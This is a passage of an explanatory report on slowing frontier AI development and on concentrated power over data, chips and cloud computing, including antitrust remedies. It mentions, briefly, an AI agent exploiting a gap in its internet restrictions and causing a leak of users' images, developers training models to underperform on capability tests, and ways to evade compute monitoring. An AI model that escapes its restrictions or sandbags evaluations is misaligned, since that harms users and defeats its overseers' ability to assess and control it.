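The group would eventually prefer a ceiling on risk. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the company would have to keep that chance below, for example, 1% a month. In the group's example, this lowers the total risk from 75% to about 40%. The risk stays this high because the example assumes that the United States must stay ahead of China.

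The total risk allowed by a monthly ceiling depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. Three companies that each ran an independent 1% risk every month for 18 months would together create a 42% risk. If the slowdown stretched the period to 30 months, the total would be about 60%, so a regulator would have to lower the ceiling as development slowed. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate these risks yet. A government could also press the assessors to punish a company it disliked, which is harder to do with a fixed quota for everyone.

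### Why a developer may refuse to stop alone

Suppose that developers A and B share a market worth 10. If both pause or both continue, each earns 5. If only one continues, it earns 9 and its rival earns 1. Continuing also creates a risk of accidents that hurt both companies, whichever of them is responsible. Let the expected loss be 4 for each company if both continue, 2 for each if only one does, and zero if both pause. Subtracting the losses from the earnings gives these results:

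| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −1, B gets 7 |
| **A continues** | A gets 7, B gets −1 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by continuing whether B pauses (7 rather than 5) or continues (1 rather than −1). B faces the same choice, so both continue and get 1 each, although they could have had 5 each by pausing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

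In this example, a company gains 2 more by continuing than by pausing, whatever its rival does. It will pause if the fine for continuing, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is more than 2. With a fine of 4, inspectors would need a better than even chance of catching a company that cheated.

The companies' beliefs about the danger also matter. If they expect higher losses, of 5 each when one company continues and 8 each when both do, continuing alone is worth 4, less than the 5 from a joint pause. But pausing alone is worth −4, worse than the −3 from continuing together. Each company would stop if it were sure that the other had stopped too.

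The Anthropic Institute, a research unit within Anthropic, took roughly this position in June 2026, when it offered a pause if rivals verifiably paused too. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* repeats its author's verdict from that time, that the offer was "a pledge that never has to be kept" because one rival would always refuse. The criticism is fair as long as nobody can verify a pause. With working inspections, a group of rivals could stop and see whether Anthropic did the same.

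Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits the 1975 Asilomar conference, a precedent for restraint, with keeping research on new DNA technologies from getting ahead of knowledge of the risks. It contrasts this with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result. Boeing is the closer parallel because AI developers compete for customers and investors. Even if they want to cooperate, they may need government help, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

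### Checking chips and data centres

Computing hardware is easier to track than software. A frontier training run takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and the data centres that hold them use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Inspectors could trace the chips through sales records and count them at each site. They would then have to find out what the chips were doing.

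Large training runs and inference usually produce different patterns of network traffic. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange data to keep one model's parameters synchronised. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer customers, can use a much smaller group of chips that needs little contact with other groups. Inspectors could attach devices called network taps to the cables and look for the pattern of a training run. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's plan for an international pause, would have engineers refit data centres so that they could only run inference. Cryptographic proofs might also let a company show what kind of program it had run without revealing the model.

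The group thinks embedded auditors and government penalties should be enough within one country, since a company is unlikely to tamper physically with its own data centres. Governments have more ways to cheat. They could interfere with equipment before it is installed, or run chips that no inspector monitors, which the group calls dark compute. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore need stronger hardware checks, which engineers have yet to develop.

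Even at a monitored site, training and inference are hard to separate. Developers often improve a model by having it attempt many problems and then training it on the best attempts. Producing the attempts is inference, so during a pause a company could stockpile them for later training, or pay an outside firm to produce them. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. To enforce that, inspectors would have to count chips and also examine the data itself, which could expose customers' private conversations.

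Better algorithms create another problem by reducing the number of chips a developer needs. If the computation required for some dangerous capability halved every year, a training run that took 80,000 chips today would take 10,000 in three years. A limit based on chips would have to tighten every year to keep the same effect.

A limit based on capability would avoid this, but it would require someone to measure capability. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. Developers might also train models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and by having other AI systems review the developer's research.

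### What the companies have done

No laboratory paused in 2023. The first halts came three years later, and the companies that announced them chose the terms.

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security, which it said came "at a real competitive cost". Its statement gives no length for the pause. 凤凰网, relaying a report by TechCrunch, linked the decision to a series of incidents. In one, an agent exploited a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images.

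Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect its models' parameters from theft and to improve alignment, and it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei said he could extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

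The delay affects one training run, and smaller-scale research continues, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes. Lifland estimates it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. The 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept it up. Lifland expects it to postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and Gould and Bostock expect it to postpone superintelligence by 37 days. These estimates count only the time gained. Using six weeks to make theft much harder could reduce the danger even if Anthropic's next model arrived only a few days late.

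Outsiders can confirm little of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. In a securities filing on 26 October, the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. Since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, Anthropic probably did move the date.

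An earlier decision unrelated to training may have set Anthropic back more. The company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later said that it had probably lost "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months as a result.

### How the American and Chinese governments have responded

President Donald Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, as Alberto reports. On 29 September he still signed an accord on AI safety with leading technology executives. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says each company is to have four layers of oversight: its own safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and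 Nvidia, and notes that nobody can enforce the accord in court. The accord sets no limit on the pace of development, but its outside auditors could be a first step towards Amodei's embedded evaluators.

China's state-run *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and protect American dominance. The accusation had some basis. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei insisted a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. Beijing has little reason to join a slowdown on those terms.

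The American and Chinese governments are still talking, and the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the two countries to use their talks to write joint guidelines on rapid advances in AI and prepare ways to verify them. Susan Rice, President Barack Obama's former national security adviser, has instead proposed going straight to a freeze with China. *Plan A* would also have both countries stop frontier research, for a couple of years, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. The article compared the plan's picture of world leaders setting aside self-interest to a fairy tale.

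If China refused, the United States could still slow down alone for a while. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Much of Chinese developers' progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and adopting American methods, so a halt in the United States would slow them too. American companies' security is also weak enough that if they built a more capable model, China might soon steal it.

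Amodei hopes to gain about a year. But Lifland and his colleagues think making AI very safe will take many years of slower development, which only an international agreement could provide. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without falling behind.

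### What people would lose by waiting

Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Fist and Khan add the prospect of abundant robotic labour. On this view, every year of delay prolongs illness and poverty that AI could relieve.

Supporters of a pause reply that society has barely begun to use the models it already has. Semafor argued that present capabilities could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today. The AI Futures Project's quotas would also leave most of the companies' compute for customers. This answers the economic objection well, because businesses take years to put a new technology to work. It is less convincing for medicine, because if finding a cure requires a more capable model, wider use of today's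 models won't help the patients who need that cure.

About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of just over eight billion. Suppose, very generously, that more capable AI would prevent all of these deaths. A one-year delay would then result in the deaths of about 0.7% of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points.

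The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 5%, which is high enough to allow a reduction of that size. The superforecasters' median for extinction was 0.38%, so even eliminating the risk wouldn't justify the delay on these assumptions. No AI system would prevent all deaths in its first year, so the true threshold is lower, perhaps much lower. But the delay still has to reduce the risk by some amount. If safety research made no progress during that year, the delay might lead to more deaths without making anyone safer.

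## How does control of data and computing become power?

A pause would stop some training runs, but Google would still own its search engine and Microsoft would still sell office software. Critics of concentrated data power see that as the real problem. *Artificial Power*, an AI Now Institute report by Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), makes the fullest version of their case. It argues that a few large technology companies turn their control of data, compute and access to customers into power over users, workers and governments.

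The argument has several steps, and any of them could fail. A company might own a lot of data and gain little from it, or dominate a market and still lose its political fights.

### Data and the feedback loop

Some services improve as more people use them. When someone searches the web and clicks on the third result, the company learns that this result was probably the best one and can move it up for the next person. Better results attract more users, whose clicks improve the results further. In 2024, a federal judge ruled that Google held an illegal search monopoly and found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined.

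The strength of this feedback loop depends on how many new users each improvement attracts. Suppose a service gains 10 million users, and the improvements made with their data attract another 6 million. If every later round is also 60% as large as the one before, the total gain is:

$$10 + 6 + 3.6 + \dots = \frac{10}{1-0.6} = 25 \text{ million}$$

That is a big advantage, but even a strong loop tends to weaken, because extra data usually helps less the more a company already has. If each round instead brought in at least as many users as the last, the service would keep growing until it ran out of people.

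The loop is probably weaker for chatbots than for search, because a conversation often doesn't show whether the answer was right. Developers can train on users' ratings, but people also reward flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and said that training on users' ratings had contributed. Coding agents produce more useful feedback because a program either runs or fails.

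ChatGPT has lost market share, although a runaway loop should have increased it. Its share of browser visits to AI assistants fell from 71.8% in October 2025 to 56.4% in September 2026, according to Similarweb data in Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026). Over the same period, Google's Gemini rose from 13.6% to 25% and Anthropic's Claude from 2.3% to 9.6%.

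Browser visits are a small part of chatbot use, though. When the marketing agency Graphite included mobile apps, also using Similarweb's estimates, ChatGPT's share from July to September 2026 was 81.4%, according to *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026). Claude had 6.8% and Gemini 5%. ChatGPT's share is falling on this measure too. Its sessions grew 24% in a year while the total for six assistants grew 37%, according to Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (2026). Those growth rates imply that its share a year earlier was about 90%.

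### Chips, data centres and money

Most organisations cannot afford the compute needed to develop frontier AI models. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the computation used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, while AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective a year. Even at fourfold growth, these rates imply that the cost of a frontier run roughly triples every year. OpenAI reportedly spent 16 billion dollars on cloud computing in 2025, and its president testified that it would spend 50 billion on compute in 2026. Both figures include running models for customers as well as training them.

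The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It tracks purchases of AI chips and converts each type into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip, based on peak speed. These figures cover ownership, but companies often use chips they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute. Together with xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, they probably used less than half of the world total.

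The companies that own the chips depend on a few designers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia supplied 62.5% of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped from April to June 2026, and Google 25.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. Epoch AI bases Nvidia's figure largely on the company's reported revenue. The Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES, which counts chips rather than computing power, expects Nvidia's share to be 33.1% in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追* (2026).

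There is other evidence that Nvidia's position is weakening. JPMorgan found that Nvidia's share of future computing agreements with leading AI developers had dropped to 39%, from more than 80% in 2023–2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge*. But much of the gain goes to Google, which already owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute. Nvidia and many of its rivals also use the same manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, so a new chip designer adds competition without removing the manufacturing bottleneck.

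### Do three firms hold two thirds of American cloud capacity?

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon received 26% of what businesses around the world spent on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, for a total of 61% (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). These widely quoted figures from Synergy Research Group measure worldwide spending, so they don't support the common claim that the three companies control about two thirds of American cloud capacity.

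The three largest cloud providers' combined share was 63% a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Some journalists have reported this as two thirds. TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3* gives 63% in its text. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) gives a combined 67%, but the individual shares it lists (28%, 20% and 15%) add up to 63%.

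The United States makes up 44% of the world market, according to ServerNews' *Квартальный объём мирового рынка облачных инфраструктур вырос в полтора раза* (2026), so the three firms' shares there could be quite different. Spending is also a poor measure of capacity, since it depends on prices and leaves out the servers that companies use for their own products. The figures show only that three firms receive about three fifths of the world's cloud spending. AI services make up only about a third of that market, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026).

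Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal firms score 2,500. The American merger guidelines of 2023 treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Applied to the shares above and those of the smaller firms, the index gives these results:

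| Layer | What the shares measure | Largest shares | Approximate HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | Business spending worldwide, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | 1,360 |
| AI chips | Computing power shipped, second quarter of 2026 | Nvidia 62.5%, Google 25.4% | at least 4,550 |
| Chatbots, browser only | Visits, September 2026 | ChatGPT 56.4%, Gemini 25%, Claude 9.6% | 3,920 |
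| Chatbots, browser and mobile apps | Sessions, third quarter of 2026 | ChatGPT 81.4%, Claude 6.8%, Gemini 5% | 6,720 |

Cloud services, which get much of the critics' attention, are the least concentrated of these markets. The index probably understates the big three's position because it treats every company as independent. For example, Synergy now counts Anthropic as a cloud provider with 2% of the market, yet Anthropic rents most of its compute from Amazon and Google.

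### Reaching customers

A company with a popular product can add AI to it without persuading anyone to try something new. Google has built Gemini into its search engine and email, and Microsoft has put its Copilot assistant into Windows and Office. AI-written answers now appear in 62% of American Google searches. Brennan and colleagues think control of popular products will become more valuable as models get cheaper and harder to tell apart, because customers will choose whichever model is built into the products they already use.

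In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest for a fraction of the computing cost. Nvidia's shares fell by almost 17% in a day, but those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. Investors seemed to expect cheaper AI to hurt Nvidia, which sells chips, and help companies that could offer it to their existing customers.

Claude doesn't fit this theory well. Anthropic owns no browser, phone operating system or office suite, but visits to Claude grew by 540%, and only 0.46% of its traffic came from paid advertising links (Rijo, 2026, *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*). Copilot gets only 1.5% of browser visits to AI assistants despite Microsoft's huge customer base, though that figure excludes its use inside Windows and Office. Infobae credits Google's distribution for much of Gemini's rise, but the rise also coincided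 with the release of a better model, Gemini 3, and the visit figures can't separate the two causes.

### How investment ties the layers together

Cloud companies have invested heavily in the developers that rent from them. Suppose a cloud company invests 10 billion dollars in a developer, and the developer agrees to spend it all on that company's cloud. If the service costs 6 billion to provide, the investor gives up only 6 billion in resources for its stake, and it also reports 10 billion in sales. The developer gets compute it couldn't otherwise afford, but its supplier is now also a part-owner.

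Microsoft's early deal with OpenAI followed this pattern. OpenAI got cloud computing at a steep discount, and in return promised Microsoft billions of dollars in cloud spending and a share of its future revenue. By mid-2025, according to Brennan and colleagues, Microsoft was entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue and had access to its intellectual property. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Large technology companies supplied two thirds of the money invested in generative AI start-ups in 2023.

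Chip suppliers have started doing the same. JPMorgan found that over three recent quarters, Nvidia spent 58% of the cash from its operations on acquisitions and stakes in other companies, including some that buy its chips. Nvidia invested in CoreWeave, a cloud start-up that once looked like an alternative to the big providers. But CoreWeave depended heavily on business from Microsoft, as its accounts showed when it prepared to go public in 2025.

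The ties between developers and their first backers have since loosened. OpenAI now also rents computing power from Google and Amazon. Anthropic uses Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, and has agreed to pay up to 15 billion dollars a year for an entire xAI data centre and part of another, according to Epoch AI. Two of its suppliers, Google and xAI, make chatbots that compete with Claude. Either could try to weaken Anthropic by withholding compute, but it would lose the rent, and Anthropic could rent from another supplier. The threat is more serious when compute is scarce, because other suppliers may have none to spare.

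### The case that the market is competitive

In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026), a law professor at the University of Southern California, considers the same investments a sensible division of labour. Large platforms have money and data centres, while start-ups are good at building models. Barnett argues that the partnerships make it easier for newcomers to enter the market. Most developers work with several platforms, which limits the power of any one of them. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, made a similar case to Congress in 2025.

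The success of OpenAI and Anthropic supports Barnett's argument. Neither started with a large consumer business, and both have overtaken most of the companies that did. In June 2025, Brennan and colleagues wrote in *Artificial Power* that AI had no profitable uses and that none were "even on the horizon". They also thought OpenAI was unlikely to make money from ChatGPT's users. Anthropic's annualized revenue then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Revenue isn't profit, but this much demand gives a newcomer money and bargaining power that the report didn't anticipate.

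Barnett also points out that dominant technology companies often lose their lead. Nokia and BlackBerry once seemed unbeatable in mobile phones, and Microsoft Office lost customers to Google's free alternatives. But Apple and Google took over the phone market, so in both cases power moved to companies that are now among the largest in the world. Barnett also gives the example of Facebook losing teenagers to TikTok, but in the survey he cites, the share of American teenagers using Instagram, which Facebook's owner also controls, rose from 52% to 62%.

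Prices are better evidence of competition. Using a model about as good as GPT-3.5 cost 20 dollars per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents by October 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index. But the price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026. IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Google Cloud's operating margin rose from 23.7% to 36.2% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Competition between developers can lower the price of a given level of ability while the companies that supply their compute earn more.

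Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone with enough compute can run, also limit what American developers can charge. They trail the frontier by only months, although Chinese firms own just about 5% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. These firms can use more compute than they own because they also rent it abroad. Nvidia attributes 2.2% of its revenue to customers in China, but DIGITIMES estimates that smuggling, overseas data centres and remote rental bring the Chinese share of Nvidia's data-centre business to 15–25%. The success of Chinese developers makes a permanent monopoly on models unlikely, but it doesn't show that they could reach the frontier without large amounts of compute or American models to learn from.

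### Is data still the scarce input?

Compute now appears to be scarcer than data. Demand for Nvidia's chips still far exceeds supply, according to DIGITIMES, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said customers use new computing capacity almost as fast as the company installs it. Anthropic built frontier models without a search engine or social network to supply data, but it needed Amazon's and Google's data centres.

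The prices developers pay support the same conclusion. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors 1.5 billion dollars to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated copies of their books. This was one of the largest copyright settlements ever, but it equals about a tenth of what Anthropic may pay xAI for compute in one year. The comparison is imperfect because developers have taken much of their training data without paying for it. If courts or legislatures made them license all of it, data would cost more, and large companies could afford it more easily than small ones.

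Some kinds of data are still hard to get. Any developer can copy the public web, but only Google has its search records, and only a company with popular coding agents can see where those agents fail in ordinary work. Hospitals and banks hold records that no outsider can collect. Access to such data could determine who builds the best specialised products, even if only companies with enough compute can train a frontier model.

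### From market power to harm

A company that doesn't expect its users to leave has less reason to protect their privacy. Brennan and colleagues give the example of surveillance pricing, in which sellers use personal data to decide how much to charge each customer. Competition can give users an alternative. When ChatGPT began showing ads to people on its free plan in early 2026, Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials promoting Claude as ad-free. But competitors may also collect more data to catch up, so more companies don't guarantee better privacy.

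Large companies have also obtained public money and favourable laws. Indiana exempts data centres from its 7% sales tax on electricity for up to 50 years. One large data centre could spend $492.6 million a year on power, so the exemption would be worth about $34.5 million a year, or more than $1.7 billion over 50 years. The state may be getting little in return, since a Microsoft executive responsible for choosing sites told the New York Times that he couldn't think of a site decision that tax incentives had settled.

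In 2025, Virginia legislators from both parties proposed several bills to make data centres more transparent and stop them from passing costs on to other customers. A political action committee linked to the industry gave state legislators more than $100,000. All but one of the bills failed, and the governor vetoed the remaining one. This fits the claim that money bought influence, but the legislators might have voted the same way without the donations, because data centres also bring tax revenue and construction jobs.

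*Artificial Power* is less convincing on household electricity bills. It attributes a 37% rise in Georgia to data centres, but the state's main utility was also charging customers for two new nuclear reactors and expensive fuel.

Public bodies can become dependent on a large technology company without signing a contract with it. California awarded nearly $236 million in contracts to five firms, including the consultancy Deloitte, to overhaul its unemployment system. Deloitte has a partnership with Google Cloud, which makes Gemini the easiest model for it to add to its government work. Once an agency has built its records and staff training around one provider's tools, moving to another is expensive. When many institutions share a provider, a single fault can also disrupt them all at once, as in October 2025, when a failure at Amazon's cloud division affected several British banks and the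 website of the country's tax authority.

Brennan and colleagues also blame AI for worsening conditions at work, but some of their best examples involve small companies. Hubstaff sells software that tracks employees' time and productivity, and Appriss uses algorithms to predict which shop workers will steal. Brennan and colleagues reply that small vendors depend on the big companies' cloud services and find it hard to leave. They admit that someone could say the same of any small business that buys electricity from a monopoly. Lock-in explains why the cloud companies profit from this software, but not why employers want to monitor their staff. Employers would probably still want to if the software came from a hundred independent firms.

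Authors have a stronger complaint about power, because one writer can't bargain on equal terms with a company that wants millions of books. Barnett agrees that AI developers have infringed copyright on a large scale. He considers this infringement a more likely market failure than monopoly and wants courts or legislatures to strengthen authors' rights. Small developers can also copy books without permission, so more competition alone wouldn't get authors paid.

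### Political power without a large market share

Market concentration is one source of political power, but companies and their owners can have either without the other. Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok, gets about 2% of visits to AI assistants, but in early 2025 Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency, whose staff gained access to sensitive federal databases. His influence came from his wealth and his support for President Trump.

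Nvidia dominates the world market for AI chips, but it couldn't stop the American government from restricting its sales to China. Jensen Huang, who ran the company at the time, repeatedly criticised the policy. Nvidia's share of AI chips shipped in China fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, only six percentage points ahead of Huawei's, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). Beijing was also pushing Chinese companies to buy domestic chips.

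An industry can also win political fights when no single company dominates it. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest models. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, but so did venture capital firms and many founders of small start-ups, who warned that it would damage innovation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

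## How could that power be broken up, and what have attempts achieved?

The American government has recently gone to court three times to break up large technology companies and lost each time, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Google still owns its browser and its advertising exchange, and Meta still owns Instagram and WhatsApp. But governments can weaken a dominant company without splitting it up, by making it share its data, treat its customers equally or collect less information.

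### Spreading data or reducing it

A regulator worried about Google's store of search records could order Google to delete them or share them with rivals. Either order would weaken Google, but sharing would also give more companies a record of what people have searched for.

Governments can likewise either buy chips for universities and small companies or limit how much compute anyone may use, as a pause would.

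People who mainly fear monopoly tend to prefer sharing, while those who mainly fear surveillance tend to prefer limits. These aims can conflict, because a privacy rule can help the largest company. The European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites soon cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15% for European visitors. Concentration among those suppliers rose by about 17%, because websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than Google. The effect faded within months.

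The table gives the likely direction of each remedy's effects. Most entries are judgements, because governments have tried few of these remedies on AI companies.

| Remedy | Spread or reduce? | Concentration | Privacy | Speed of AI development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced sale of a business | Spreads ownership | Falls, unless another giant buys it | Little change | Unclear |
| Separating cloud companies from model developers | Spreads ownership | Falls | Little change | Slower at first, then unclear |
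| Duty to treat customers equally | Spreads access | Little change, but less power over customers | Little change | Slightly faster for new products |
| Compulsory data sharing and interoperability | Spreads data and access | Falls | Worse, unless anonymisation works | Faster |
| Merger control | Keeps ownership spread out | Stops it rising | Slightly better if it keeps datasets apart | Unclear |
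| Limits on data collection | Reduces data | May rise | Better | Slower |
| Deletion of unlawfully trained models | Reduces data and models | Little change | Better | Slower for the offender |
| Publicly owned compute | Spreads compute | Falls slightly | Little change | Faster |

### Forcing a company to sell

In a forced sale, a court orders a company to sell one of its businesses to a buyer the government accepts. The order usually keeps the seller out of that market for some years so it can't build a replacement.

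The Department of Justice sought a breakup in a case about Google's website advertising business. When someone opens a page, a program called an ad server chooses which advertisement to show, often after an exchange has held an instant auction among advertisers. Google owns the leading ad server for publishers, DFP, and the leading exchange, AdX, which keeps 20% of each sale. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised both markets and tied the two products together. Google had also set auction rules that favoured its own exchange (Montoya, 2026, *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*). The department wanted Google to sell AdX, publish the code that picks the winning bid and, if that wasn't enough, sell the rest of DFP.

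In September 2026, Judge Brinkema refused to order Google to sell AdX, its ad exchange. To justify a breakup, the government had to show a strong causal link between Google's illegal conduct and its monopoly, and she found that lawful advantages had also contributed, according to National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*. She also thought a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky". During the trial, she had asked who could buy AdX, since a purchase by an obvious buyer such as Microsoft would need its own antitrust review. Digiday's *Why Google's ad business escaped a breakup* adds that appeals could have delayed a sale for years, while rules on Google's conduct could take effect within a year.

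She chose those rules instead. Google must let rival ad servers receive live bids from AdX on the same terms as DFP, and let publishers take their data to a competitor. It must also drop a rule that stopped publishers from setting different minimum prices for different exchanges. The government's own expert estimated that this change alone would cut AdX's fee from 20% to about 16.6%. A publisher would then receive about $834 of every $1,000 advertisers spend through AdX, up from $800.

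The Department of Justice (2026) described the result as "substantial relief". Vaheesan (2026) argues in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that the judges in the two Google cases found serious offences but let the company keep its competitive advantages. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which had supported a breakup. Constantin (2026) reports in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* that the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, had also concluded that only a sale would fix the same conduct.

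Critics of conduct rules point out that a company that owns both products still gains by favouring itself, so someone has to keep watching it. Brinkema replied that distrust alone can't justify a breakup. She gave a monitor access to Google's source code for six years, rather than the 15 the government wanted. The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds* reports that Google plans to appeal against the ruling on its ad server. The two sides were still working on the final text of the order in mid-November, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*.

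### The Meta case and merger control

The FTC sued Meta in December 2020 to force it to sell Instagram and WhatsApp, arguing that Meta had bought them, in 2012 and 2014, to remove competitors. Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FTC in November 2025 because Meta, whatever power it once had, now faced competition from TikTok and YouTube.

The FTC argues that keeping in touch with friends and family is a separate market, in which TikTok hardly competes. Meta replies that friends' posts make up less than 15% of what people see in Facebook's feed and 5% in Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). A federal appeals court in Washington will hear the FTC's appeal in January 2027, the same month as the appeal in the Google search case, according to Perlman's *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (2026).

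Five years passed between the FTC's complaint and the ruling. AI markets can change much faster than that, and a monopoly suit filed against OpenAI in 2023 would have been out of date before the trial. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures on what businesses pay for access to AI models. OpenAI's share of this market fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27% in 2025, by which time Anthropic had 40%.

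Merger control avoids this problem by stopping a purchase before the two companies combine. Nvidia gave up its plan to buy the chip designer Arm in February 2022, two months after the FTC sued to block it. But the authorities have to predict which purchases will matter, and in 2012 the FTC reviewed Facebook's purchase of Instagram and let it through.

AI companies have also found ways to get most of what they want from a start-up without buying it. In July 2025, Google paid about 2.4 billion dollars to hire the leaders of Windsurf, which made an AI coding tool, and to license its technology, without taking a stake in the company. Britain's competition authority treated a similar deal between Microsoft and the start-up Inflection as a merger, then approved it, so regulators can apply merger law to such deals if they choose to.

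### Separating cloud companies from model developers

Structural separation, a ban on owning two businesses whose interests conflict, doesn't require proof that a company broke the law. If Congress applied it to cloud services and AI models, Google would have to give up either its cloud business or Gemini, and Amazon and Microsoft would face the same choice. A strict version would also make cloud companies sell their stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. A cloud company with no model of its own would have no competitive reason to make an AI developer wait longer for scarce chips.

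AI Now recommended the Ending Platform Monopolies Act in 2023, but Congress never passed it. The best American precedent for a breakup is the telephone company AT&T. The government sued AT&T in 1974, the company agreed in 1982 to give up its local networks, and the split took effect in 1984. For years afterward, the new local companies couldn't sell long-distance service.

Opponents warn that separation would lose the advantages of scale. Google designs its chips, data centres and models to work together, and separate companies might do this less well. However, OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier with rented computers, which suggests that a developer doesn't need to own the whole chain. Their success also weakens the case for separation, because the current cloud owners didn't shut them out.

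Another objection is that a breakup would help China. Ramzanali and Rajan argue that the United States needs open, competitive markets to keep its lead. The effect would depend largely on which businesses the government separates. Separating Google's cloud from Gemini would leave every data centre intact, and Gemini's new owner could rent the same chips. Splitting the cloud business into several small companies would make a very large training run harder to arrange.

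### Equal treatment for customers

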